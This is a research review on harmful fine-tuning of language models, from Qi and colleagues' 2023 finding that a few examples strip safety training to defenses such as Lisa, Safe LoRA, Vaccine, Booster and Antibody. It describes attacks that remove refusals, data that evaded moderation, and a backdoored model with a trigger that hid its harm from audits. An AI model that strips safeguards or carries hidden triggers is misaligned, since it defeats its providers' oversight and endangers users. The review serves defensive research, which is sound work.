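# Research on harmful fine-tuning after Xiangyu Qi's 2023 paper

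## The 2023 findings and the problem they set

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes or weakens a language model's safety training, whether or not the person running it intends this. Several research groups independently measured the effect in October 2023. Many later defenses start from one of their papers, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They removed most of a commercial model's refusals with ten examples, for less than twenty cents, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals.

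A company builds a chat model in two broad phases. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text from a very large corpus that includes harmful text. Safety alignment then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, usually through sample conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the model for answers people prefer. Customers and outside developers often adapt the finished model to their own tasks, such as tutoring or legal drafting, by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset.

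Each example in that dataset pairs an input xᵢ with a desired answer aᵢ. If θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that minimizes

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ ; θ + Δθ),

which amounts to making the desired answers as probable as possible. Nothing in the sum refers to refusals. They survive only if the change that fits the new data happens to leave them alone.

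Most people who fine-tune a large model do not update every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so a layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) point out in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that the resulting file is small enough to pass around and attach to a model much like a plugin.

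### What Qi and colleagues measured

Qi and colleagues chose two models with different kinds of access. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo private but accepted training data from customers, ran the training on its own machines and gave each customer access to the result. Meta published the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model with seven billion parameters, so anyone could download and retrain it. In both cases, the attacker supplied the data and otherwise used the vendor's ordinary training procedure.

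To compare safety before and after fine-tuning, the researchers assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit, including malware, fraud and invasion of privacy. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), using the policy and a scoring guide. The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

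Because the judge is a language model, four of the authors checked its scores against their own ratings of 400 answers. Agreement on the five-point scale was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by chance) of 0.54. It rose to 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful. The scores are therefore more reliable for identifying large differences between models than small ones.

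The study distinguishes three levels of risk by the kind of data the user uploads: openly harmful examples, examples that do damage without openly harmful content, and ordinary benign datasets. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after training. The rates before training vary because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
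|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (benign), one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign), one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 and weakened the model's safety well beyond the training examples, none of which appeared in the test. The ten examples without openly harmful content are a bigger problem for a company that screens uploads, because neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Using LoRA did not protect the model. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, training on 100 harmful examples produced a harmfulness rate of 80.6% with LoRA and 80.0% with full fine-tuning.

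Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers, also eroded refusals, which was the finding that most surprised people who had thought of this as a problem of bad actors. The size of the effect depended heavily on the data, the training and the test. The researchers first removed the examples that touched on safety, 1,902 of Alpaca's roughly 52,000, to imitate a user who takes no precautions. More aggressive training than Meta recommends raised the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 16.1% to as much as 46.4% on the original test, which used GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers also tested Llama-2-7b-Chat on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, using a keyword search for refusals instead of the GPT-4 judge. On that test, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of instructions the model did not refuse from 0% to only 5.2%,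 while fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised it to 95.6%.

Qi and colleagues emphasized that developers had used thousands or millions of data points for safety training, yet at most a hundred examples undid it. They concluded that current methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They inferred this from the model's behavior and did not examine what had changed inside the weights. Consistent with their conclusion, GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored 7.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, after training on 100 harmful examples, compared with 8.00 before. The attack seems to have uncovered abilities that the model already had, as one would expect if alignment had trained it to withhold them.

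Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes for the benign case without deciding between them. New training may overwrite old training, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Or the aims of helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training a model to be more helpful also makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### The order of the early papers

Yang, Wang and colleagues posted *Shadow Alignment* on October 4, 2023, one day before the paper by Qi and colleagues. The two groups made their discoveries in parallel, and neither paper cites the other. The dates come from *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The survey lists a third paper on the subject, by Yi and colleagues, under October 5 as well.

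Yang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, but more of them, with eight from five organizations in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. They trained each on 100 harmful examples, then asked 200 questions from three categories of harm that the training data had left out. The models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before the attack, and to between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards. With only 50 examples, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model reached 93.0%. Although the training data consisted of single exchanges in English, the change carried over to longer conversations and to Chinese and French.

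General ability hardly changed. The smaller Llama 2 model's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading went from 47.2 to 47.3, and the larger model's went from 55.8 to 55.1. An attacker therefore ends up with a model about as capable as the original. These violation rates are not comparable with the harmfulness rates in the table above, which count only answers that earned the judge's worst score. Both studies show the same pattern, though, and *Shadow Alignment* makes it hard to attribute that pattern to one company's safety training. Only Qi and colleagues tested a commercial service and benign data.

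Work on remedies had begun before either paper. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) assumed that the weights of powerful models would eventually become generally accessible, through publication or leaks. They proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task would require more data or computation, ideally so much more that an adversary would rather start from scratch. In a small test, they largely prevented a BERT-style model, an older and much smaller kind of language model, from learning to identify people's gender while preserving its ability to classify their professions. Peter Henderson later co-authored the October 2023 paper, which describes this line of work as a promising direction.

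In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (September 2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned models that had no safety alignment. They found that the models became considerably safer when safety examples made up about 3% of the instruction data, a few hundred examples in all. With too many such examples, the models refused harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous. Qi and colleagues added this safety data when fine-tuning models that were already aligned, with partial success.

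Larger models were no safer. By the end of 2023, Lermen and colleagues had cut the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 1% for under $200. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to raise GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 6.8% to 94.9%, as they report in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that by December OpenAI was blocking harmful datasets for GPT-4 but accepting benign ones, which raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. Alpaca had a far smaller effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising its score from 1.29 to 2.47, although the datasets and test prompts differed.

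### The harmful ratio

Later researchers needed a common way to describe attacks of different strength. Huang and colleagues adopt the harmful ratio in their survey, which is the share p of harmful examples in the dataset a user uploads. The remaining 1 − p is ordinary task data. The attacks with openly harmful examples in the October papers have p = 1, a scraped dataset that a customer failed to clean might have p = 0.05, and benign fine-tuning has p = 0. The definition leaves out intent, which suits providers because they cannot see a user's intent.

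The survey also varied p in experiments on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A higher harmful ratio brought more harmful answers, while accuracy on the user's own task stayed about the same, so a provider who checks only task performance will not notice the damage. The model fitted its original safety examples less and less well and became better at predicting harmful answers, including ones absent from the training data. Some defenses try to preserve the safety training that fine-tuning erodes, and others target the harmful knowledge it revives.

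The harmful ratio p, as a single number, leaves out some of what was troubling in 2023. Ten examples with no openly harmful content broke the safety training of both models, though any filter would put their p at zero. Datasets with p = 0 also differ in how much they weaken safety. The survey used SST2, a collection of film-review sentences that the model learns to label as positive or negative. Training on it alone barely affected safety, which the survey gives as one reason for choosing such gentle training. Alpaca, which trains the model to comply with open-ended instructions, also has p = 0 but did much more damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A defense that looks sound at p = 0 on film reviews may not have been tested against the safety loss that benign data can cause.

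### Who controls the training

Whether any of this can be defended against depends first on who runs the training.

In a fine-tuning service, the user controls the data and little else. The provider holds the weights, can inspect or filter the user's data, chooses the training method, and can test the finished model before anyone uses it. It also decides how long training lasts or how much control to give the user over this. In 2023, the only training setting OpenAI let customers choose was the number of passes through their data. Because the provider hosts the finished model, it can also monitor the answers and withdraw the model. Its main constraint is that customers are paying for a model that does their task well. Huang and colleagues therefore require a defense to keep the model safe after enough training to learn the task, while letting it perform the task about as well as it would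 have without the defense.

With an open-weight model, all of these powers pass to whoever downloads it. That person picks the data and the method, trains for as long as the budget allows, and can start again if the first attempt fails. The developer can act only before release and cannot recall the model afterwards, which Lermen and colleagues urge companies to consider when deciding whether to publish. A closed model's weights can also become public by accident. Henderson and colleagues cite Meta's first Llama, which leaked online after Meta had offered it only to approved users. Once the weights are public, the practical measure of a safeguard is how much data, computation and skill it takes to remove.

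The literature sorts defenses by when they act, and the sorting largely settles where each can work:

- An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training itself, before any user retrains the model. It is available in both settings.
- A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the user's training run, for instance by limiting how far the weights may move. Only someone who controls that run can apply it.
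- A post-fine-tuning defense repairs the model after the user's training has finished. A provider can insist on the repair, whereas an attacker with a downloaded copy has no reason to carry it out.

Huang and colleagues have since added a stage before all of these, in which developers filter harmful material out of the pre-training text. The earliest example in their table of defenses dates from August 2025. For open-weight models, protection depends entirely on work done before release. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi returned to the question of how durable such work is.

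Even a provider with every power in the first setting has to find the damage before repairing it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a trigger known only to the attacker. The model's harmfulness rate on their standard safety test was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%, but it rose to 63.3% when the trigger was present.

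## Keeping a model safe when the provider runs the training

A provider can weaken an attack without detecting it. Because it runs every customer's training, it can build the same protection into every run, whether the customer is an attacker, a careless developer or someone with harmless data. The provider also has safety examples, control of the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and usually a copy of the model from before its safety alignment. Qi and colleagues, whose attacks had made these services look vulnerable, wrote that closed services have "far more control over the training process" and should use it.

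### Adding safety examples to the user's data

The simplest protection is to mix refusals into the customer's examples. Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 hostile questions from an existing collection, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into instructions and write safe replies, and reviewed the replies by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Between 500 and 1,000 pairs were enough to protect the model, with no visible loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000, the model was too cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. Safety examples written as questions gave weaker protection against harmful requests written as commands.

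Qi and colleagues tried the same safety data on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had already aligned. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the number of added safety examples in brackets.

| User's data | Before fine-tuning | No safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10), 26.4% (50), 23.0% (100) |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3), 40.0% (5), 13.0% (10) |
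| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250), 19.7% (500), 22.1% (1,000) |

Safety examples helped in every case but never fully restored the model's original safety. Qi and colleagues had expected this. OpenAI had aligned the original model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas the remedy only trains the model to imitate sample refusals, which may not produce the same level of alignment. Adding more examples may not be enough either. Going from 50 to 100 barely helped against the harmful data, and going from 500 to 1,000 did not help with Alpaca. A model that fully complies with nearly a quarter of prohibited requests is still unsafe, so later researchers looked for ways to make the same safety data more effective.

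### Lisa: limiting how far each phase can move the model

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes how the training run uses the safety examples. It comes from the Georgia Tech group that later wrote the survey of the field. The paper cites Qi and colleagues as evidence of the danger and adopts their threat model, which assumes that the provider cannot easily separate the harmful part of a customer's dataset from the rest.

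Let f(w) be the model's loss on the safety data when its weights are w, and h(w) its loss on the customer's data. The provider wants weights that keep f(w) + h(w) small. Huang and colleagues first tried alternating between the two datasets, training for K₁ steps on safety data, then K₂ steps on the customer's data, and repeating. They measured harmfulness as the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as unsafe, a different scale from Qi's. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, the score after ordinary fine-tuning was 51.6%. Alternating 500 steps of each lowered it to 46.0%, but 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps lowered it only to 48.4%. Using 900 safety steps for every 100 customer steps lowered it to 37.3%, but most of the computation then went to training the customer had not asked for.

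The researchers traced the weak result to drift. During a long phase on the customer's data, the weights travel towards values that suit that data alone, and a short safety phase cannot bring them back. Measurements fitted this account: the distance between the weights at successive switches was smallest in the run that gave safety the most steps. Lisa therefore adds a penalty, called a proximal term, for moving away from the point where the last phase ended:

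Safety phase: w̃ₜ₊₁ = argmin f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

Customer phase: wₜ₊₁ = argmin h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

Here wₜ is the result of the previous customer phase and w̃ₜ₊₁ is the result of the safety phase that follows it. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it discourages large changes much more than small ones. Setting ρ to zero restores plain alternation, while a very large ρ freezes the model. Under standard assumptions about the loss, the accompanying proof guarantees convergence only if ρ exceeds a constant that describes how abruptly the slope of the loss can change.

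The main test used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that the researchers had aligned themselves, with 5,000 training examples built around film-review sentences. Averaged over five harmful ratios from 0 to 0.3, the score was 48.28 without a defense, 46.12 with plain alternation and 39.58 with Lisa. Accuracy on the customer's task fell only from 95.32% to 94.75%. A model that spent every step on safety data still scored about 34, so Lisa removed more than half of the damage that could be removed. That score of 34 also means that these experiments started from a much weaker safety alignment than a commercial provider would have.

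Keeping the penalty without the safety data lowered the average score further, to 32.46, but accuracy fell to 87.02%. Staying close to the starting point protects the model, and the safety data lets it move far enough to learn the task. The same tension appears on harder tasks such as grade-school mathematics, where Lisa lowered the Llama 2 model's score from 52.3 to 36.8 but also lowered its accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%.

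Lisa adds little overhead when the provider uses LoRA, as in these experiments. It increased training time by 8.3% and added 3.14 gigabytes to a memory requirement of about 48 gigabytes. Neither overhead grows with the size of the customer's dataset.

### Safe LoRA: editing the update afterwards

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, leave the customer's training alone and correct its result. Their method needs no safety data and no further training, only two sets of weights: the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart, for which the base model from before chat training will do. For each layer they compute

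V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

which records what alignment changed. They assume that V marks out the safety-related directions in the space of possible weights, and that an update which departs from those directions is the kind that does damage.

Fine-tuning on the customer's data produces an update ΔW for each layer. A projection matrix, P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, extracts the part of ΔW that lies along the alignment directions. The method measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and PΔW, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the similarity falls below a threshold τ, the provider replaces the layer's update with its projection, and otherwise keeps the update unchanged.

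As a two-dimensional example, suppose alignment moved the weights in the direction (1, 0) and the customer's training moved them by (3, 4). The projection keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, giving (3, 0). The similarity between the update and its projection is (3×3 + 4×0) / (5×3) = 0.6. Hsu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 in one test, so the method would leave this update unchanged. An update of (1, 4) has a similarity of about 0.24, so the method would replace it with its projection, (1, 0).

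The example also shows a gap in the reasoning. An update of (−3, 0) points straight back towards the unaligned weights, yet it would pass unchanged with a similarity of 1, because the rule tests only whether an update lies along the line that alignment followed, not which way it points. In practice the researchers mostly used a faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which took under a hundredth of a second to compute, compared with about two seconds for the exact matrix. The approximation also rescales the update and favors the directions that alignment changed most. The case for Safe LoRA therefore depends more on its results than on the geometric argument.

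*Safe LoRA* reuses the 100 harmful examples, the Alpaca setup, the test requests and the five-point GPT-4 rating from Qi's paper. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research co-wrote both papers. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, the average harmfulness score was 1.058 before fine-tuning. It rose to 4.66 after training on the harmful examples and fell to 1.055 with Safe LoRA. Training on Alpaca raised the score to 2.25, and Safe LoRA brought it down to 1.09.

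For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer that LoRA had trained. The model's general ability also returned almost exactly to its original level, so the correction may have done little more than cancel the fine-tuning. That is fine if the customer has no legitimate task, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for customers who do. A more informative test mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Projecting only seven layers, about 11% of the total, cut the harmfulness score from 2.63 to 1.297, and the model's summaries kept nearly all the quality gained from fine-tuning.

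Plain safety-data mixing did almost as well on that test, with a score of 1.32 and slightly better summaries. Safe LoRA did clearly better on Alpaca, where mixing scored 2.04, but the comparison favored Safe LoRA. Every experiment used a tenth as many safety examples as harmful ones, so the Alpaca baseline had ten safety examples among about 50,000 ordinary ones. Results also varied by model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its layers, and mixing made it slightly safer than Safe LoRA did on the summary task.

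### Two defenses from 2026

More recent work looks for the parts of the model where the damage happens. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine attention heads, the components that set how much each word in a text draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to a single word or symbol, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head, Liu and colleagues measure how strongly this happens on harmful answers and subtract the same measure on refusals to get the head's "sink divergence". Switching off heads with a positive sink divergence made a fine-tuned model less harmful, and switching off heads with a negative one made it more harmful.

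Surgery turns this finding into a penalty during the customer's training. The provider minimizes

h(w) + λ · average over all heads of max(0, d),

so a head adds to the loss only while its divergence is positive. The provider needs a set of harmful answers as well as a set of refusals to compute d. In the experiments, these came from the same collection as the attacker's examples, which probably flatters the method.

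*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) repairs the model after training. The method first strengthens and weakens each layer of the original aligned model in turn, counting how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to find the layer that most encourages refusal and the layer that most suppresses it. After the customer's training, the provider trains a small LoRA add-on for only those two layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe replies. Because the provider hosts the model, it can compare the model's internal representation of each question with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts, and turn on the add-on only if the question looks harmful. Other questions go to the customer's model as trained.

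Both papers use Lisa as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of answers flagged as harmful, followed by accuracy on the customer's task, each averaged over several harmful ratios. The first row repeats Lisa's original test.

| Model and task | No defense | Lisa | Newer defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 48.28 / 95.32 | 39.58 / 94.75 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 23.10 / 65.58 | 13.88 / 69.08 | Surgery: 8.42 / 68.70 |
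| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, film reviews | 11.54 / 92.39 | 1.70 / 74.17 | SLDR: 0.08 / 92.32 |

The rows use different models and different amounts of data, and the last also uses a different judge, so scores are best compared only within a row. In each row, the newer defense is clearly safer than Lisa. With SLDR, the model scored 0.00 after fine-tuning at p = 0.1, lower than the 1.50 it scored before any fine-tuning. Neither set of comparisons includes Safe LoRA, so how it compares with the newer methods is unknown.

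Lisa's results vary enough across the table that reading any one of these papers alone could mislead. Accuracy fell by half a point in its inventors' test, rose by three and a half points in the second test and fell by eighteen in the third. On another model, Gemma2-9B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that Lisa left the model more harmful than no defense did, with a score of 32.2 against 27.3. They also measured far higher overhead, with training time more than doubling and memory use rising by 51 gigabytes. They were updating all the weights instead of using LoRA, and Lisa's overhead grows with the number of weights being trained.

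The newer methods also have weaknesses. At a learning rate ten times the usual one, Surgery's harmfulness score rose to 23.3 and accuracy on the mathematics task fell to 6.2%, though a provider can refuse to train at that rate. SLDR depends on sorting questions correctly, because the damaged model answers any harmful question that slips through. It separated harmful requests from news articles without error, but that is an easy distinction, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attempts to mislead the sorting.

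### Screening and auditing

Damaging data can also pass a provider's screening, and the resulting model can pass a later audit. Defenders reply that Lisa, Safe LoRA and Surgery do not rely on either check. These methods treat every customer's run the same way, and their designers assume that some harmful data will get in. Screening then only needs to lower the proportion of harmful data that these defenses have to handle.

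Huang and colleagues tested Lisa together with a filter, a moderation model that screens the customer's data before training and misses 7.71% of harmful examples. Averaged over harmful ratios from 0.1 to 1, the share of flagged answers was 45.92% with no protection, 39.08% with the filter, 39.92% with Lisa and 34.18% with both. The combined result is close to the floor of about 34% in their other experiments. The same moderation model filtered the data and graded the answers, so both steps would have missed any kind of harm it cannot recognize.

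Screening could be improved. Qi and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge gave all 100 of their openly harmful examples the worst possible rating, although OpenAI's checks at the time had let them through. They did not expect any single measure to be perfect, but thought each would make it harder to turn a model to harmful use.

In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested representative attacks and defenses under the same conditions. Defenses built for one phase of the fine-tuning lifecycle rarely worked against attacks from another, which supports the advice to combine defenses. How well a defense worked also depended on the model's architecture and the state of its alignment, so a single combination may not work for every model. A provider therefore cannot take a published score as a guarantee for its own service,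 but it can run the same tests on its own model before accepting a customer's data and adjust the defense until the results are good enough.

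## Preparing a model to resist later harmful training

Lisa adds work every time a customer trains a model, and it protects the model only if the provider runs the training. A developer applies an alignment-stage defense just once, and it is then part of every copy of the model, including the copy on an attacker's computer.

In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported that ordinary safety training took 0.54 hours on their hardware and their own method took 1.86 hours. Fine-tuning the resulting model for a customer took 0.10 hours in both cases, so the extra time is spent only once, and a provider could serve millions of customers from one such model. Lisa, another defense, did not change safety training but raised the memory needed for each customer's run from 40.0 to 45.4 gigabytes.

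The argument is even stronger for models with published weights, because only work done before release can protect them. This is difficult because the developer must choose a defense before knowing what data, learning rate or length of training the attacker will use.

### Vaccine: practicing refusals under disturbance

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) studied what changes inside a model when harmful fine-tuning succeeds. Each layer of a model turns text into lists of numbers called hidden embeddings, which later layers use to produce the answer. They trained a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, and then ran the original safety examples through it again. The embeddings of those safety examples had moved further when a larger share of the fine-tuning data was harmful. They called this effect harmful embedding drift.

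A layer with weight matrix W turns its input x into Wx. If fine-tuning changes the matrix to W + ΔW, the same input produces Wx + ΔWx, and the extra term is the drift. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the shifted embedding no longer carries the information that later layers need to recognize a request the model should refuse. In one run, the drift began to rise at about step 1,000 and the loss on the safety examples at about step 1,500, which fits the conjecture. But the same weight changes could have caused both increases, so better evidence would come from testing whether a model trained to tolerate drift stays safe after harmful fine-tuning.

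Vaccine trains the model on refusals while disturbing its embeddings as harmfully as possible within a limit:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of f(w, ε)

Here f is the loss on the safety examples, w is the weights, and ε is the set of shifts added to the embeddings in every layer, with a combined size of at most ρ. The inner maximization finds the shifts that most weaken the model's refusals, and the outer minimization finds weights that produce the refusals despite those shifts.

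Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first computes g, the direction in which moving the embeddings would raise the loss fastest, and scales it to the permitted length ρ, giving the shift ε = ρg/‖g‖. If g were (3, 4) and ρ were 2, the shift would be (1.2, 1.6). The second pass runs the same examples with the shift in place and updates the weights. The extra pass roughly doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but memory use hardly changed. These worst-case shifts worked better than random ones, giving a harmfulness score of 49.0 and an accuracy of 93.6%. The best result with random shifts that didn't lose more than a third of the model's accuracy was a harmfulness score of 53.6 and an accuracy of 69.6%.

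As in the tests of Lisa, the scores are percentages of flagged answers. Across five harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2, with 1,000 film-review examples, Vaccine lowered the average score from 53.2 to 46.4 and accuracy from 94.4% to 93.4%. The score fell most at a ratio of 0.05, from 52.6 to 42.8. At 0.2, it fell only from 60.0 to 56.6. On grade-school mathematics, it fell only from 68.4 to 65.0.

The gains are modest partly because 43.8% of the answers from the model trained with Vaccine were already flagged before it was fine-tuned on any customer data. That share would have remained even if fine-tuning had made the model no worse.

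### Booster: slowing the fall in harmful loss

Vaccine uses only harmful requests paired with refusals, so its training does not represent how a model learns to comply. Later in 2024, the same group studied this process by fine-tuning one copy of an aligned Llama 2 model only on harmful examples and another only on film reviews. They tracked the harmful loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to harmful answers. Training on harmful examples quickly lowered this loss, while training on film reviews raised it slightly.

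Booster therefore trains the model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less. If f(w) is the loss on refusals and h(w) the loss on a set of harmful answers, the developer minimizes

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w′)], where w′ = w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖.

The weights w′ result from one simulated step of harmful training, of length α. The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss from that step, and λ sets how much the drop counts.

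Suppose the harmful loss is 2.0 and one simulated step lowers it to 1.2. With λ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, this drop of 0.8 adds a penalty of 4.0 to the objective. After training with the penalty, the same step might lower the loss only from 2.0 to 1.8. The drop would then be 0.2 and the penalty would be 1.0, so the attacker's first step would lower the loss by a quarter as much as before.

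The penalty depends only on how far the harmful loss falls. A model whose harmful loss went from 1.0 to 0.9 would incur a penalty of only 0.5, although harmful answers would be more probable from the start. The refusal loss f(w) has to keep them improbable. In the experiments, Booster's model began with a lower harmful loss than an ordinarily aligned model, but its loss declined slowly. After 2,000 steps of real fine-tuning, the ordinary model's harmful loss was well below that of Booster's model.

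Computing the exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Huang and colleagues leave them out and use ∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)], which takes three passes per step. They compared Booster with ordinary alignment, Vaccine and Lisa on 1,000 film-review examples. The table gives the percentage of flagged answers at each harmful ratio and the accuracy averaged over all five ratios.

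| Defense | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 90.4% |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 92.9% |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 91.1% |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 93.0% |

The starting model was much better aligned than the one in the Vaccine paper, so the scores in the two papers are not comparable. Booster was also far ahead on newer models. At p = 0.1, it cut the score from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B.

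Booster's lead over Lisa depends on the task and the amount of data. On mathematics, averaged over several harmful ratios, Lisa was slightly safer (a score of 10.4 against 11.5, where lower is safer) but much less accurate (12.0% against 18.1%). On open-ended instructions, Lisa scored 14.3 and Booster 36.7, which was barely better than the 40.7 without a defense. When the researchers raised the number of film-review examples from 1,000 to 2,500 at p = 0.1, Booster's score rose from 8.3 to 50.9, almost the same as Lisa's 51.5. A provider can use both defenses, since they act at different stages. Together they brought the average score on mathematics down to 1.9, with an accuracy of 13.8%.

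Booster also needs careful tuning. Fifty harmful examples were enough for the simulated attack, but with twenty the score was 54.0. Lengthening the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the score from 8.3 to 72.4, which is worse than with no defense. The harmful examples used for the defense were different from the attacker's, but both sets came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers. A real attacker may want harmful behavior that the developer's examples do not cover.

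### A narrower version of Qi's attack

*Vaccine* and *Booster* both take their account of the danger from Qi and colleagues. In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues say their threat model follows the 2023 paper. In *Booster*, they assume, as they did for Lisa, that the provider cannot separate out the harmful examples. The experiments in both papers cover only part of what Qi and colleagues showed.

The harmful ratio never exceeds 0.2 in the main tests, whereas Qi's attacks with openly harmful examples used a ratio of 1. Huang and colleagues defend the lower range by arguing that ordinary screening would catch a heavily harmful dataset. That argument is reasonable for openly harmful text, but not for Qi's ten examples that passed screening. In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues call the rise in harmfulness at higher ratios a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses. Li and colleagues see the same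 pattern in their survey and suggest that these methods may share a limit.

Little of this research still examines benign fine-tuning. *Vaccine* reports in a footnote that clean data did not effectively break alignment on any of the three tasks it tested: film reviews, news classification and mathematics. In the table above, only 1.3% of answers are flagged after fine-tuning on clean film reviews without any defense, so there is no damage to prevent. The low scores at p = 0 are therefore weak evidence of how well Vaccine or Booster would handle data like Alpaca.

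The main experiments also use narrow training settings, with the customer's learning rate fixed at 0.00001 and 20 passes through the film-review data. A provider can enforce such settings in its own service, so the assumption matters little there, but it removes much of the appeal of a defense that is supposed to keep working wherever the weights are used.

### Antibody and a hybrid of Vaccine and Booster

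In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier alignment-stage defenses may fail when fine-tuning runs for many steps or at a high learning rate, because their settings are fixed. Their method strengthens the safety training and then continues to defend the model during the customer's fine-tuning run.

In its first stage, Antibody looks for model weights in a flat region of the harmful loss, where no small change to the weights lowers that loss much. It estimates flatness by simulating one step of harmful training, and the resulting update has the same form as Booster's. Booster gives its penalty a constant coefficient λ, while Antibody recalculates the coefficient at each step and sets it to zero when ordinary safety training is already making the region flat enough.

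In the second stage, the model helps to decide which of the customer's examples to learn from. For each request x with the customer's answer y, the provider computes

r = log[probability of y given x / probability of a stock refusal given x].

An aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, which gives harmful examples a low score r. The provider converts the scores in each batch into weights that add up to one. With a standard softmax, scores of 2 and −1 become weights of about 0.95 and 0.05, so the second example would hardly affect the model. The safety training also teaches the model to refuse after a simulated training step on harmful data, so that the scores can still distinguish harmful examples from safe ones if some harmful data gets through.

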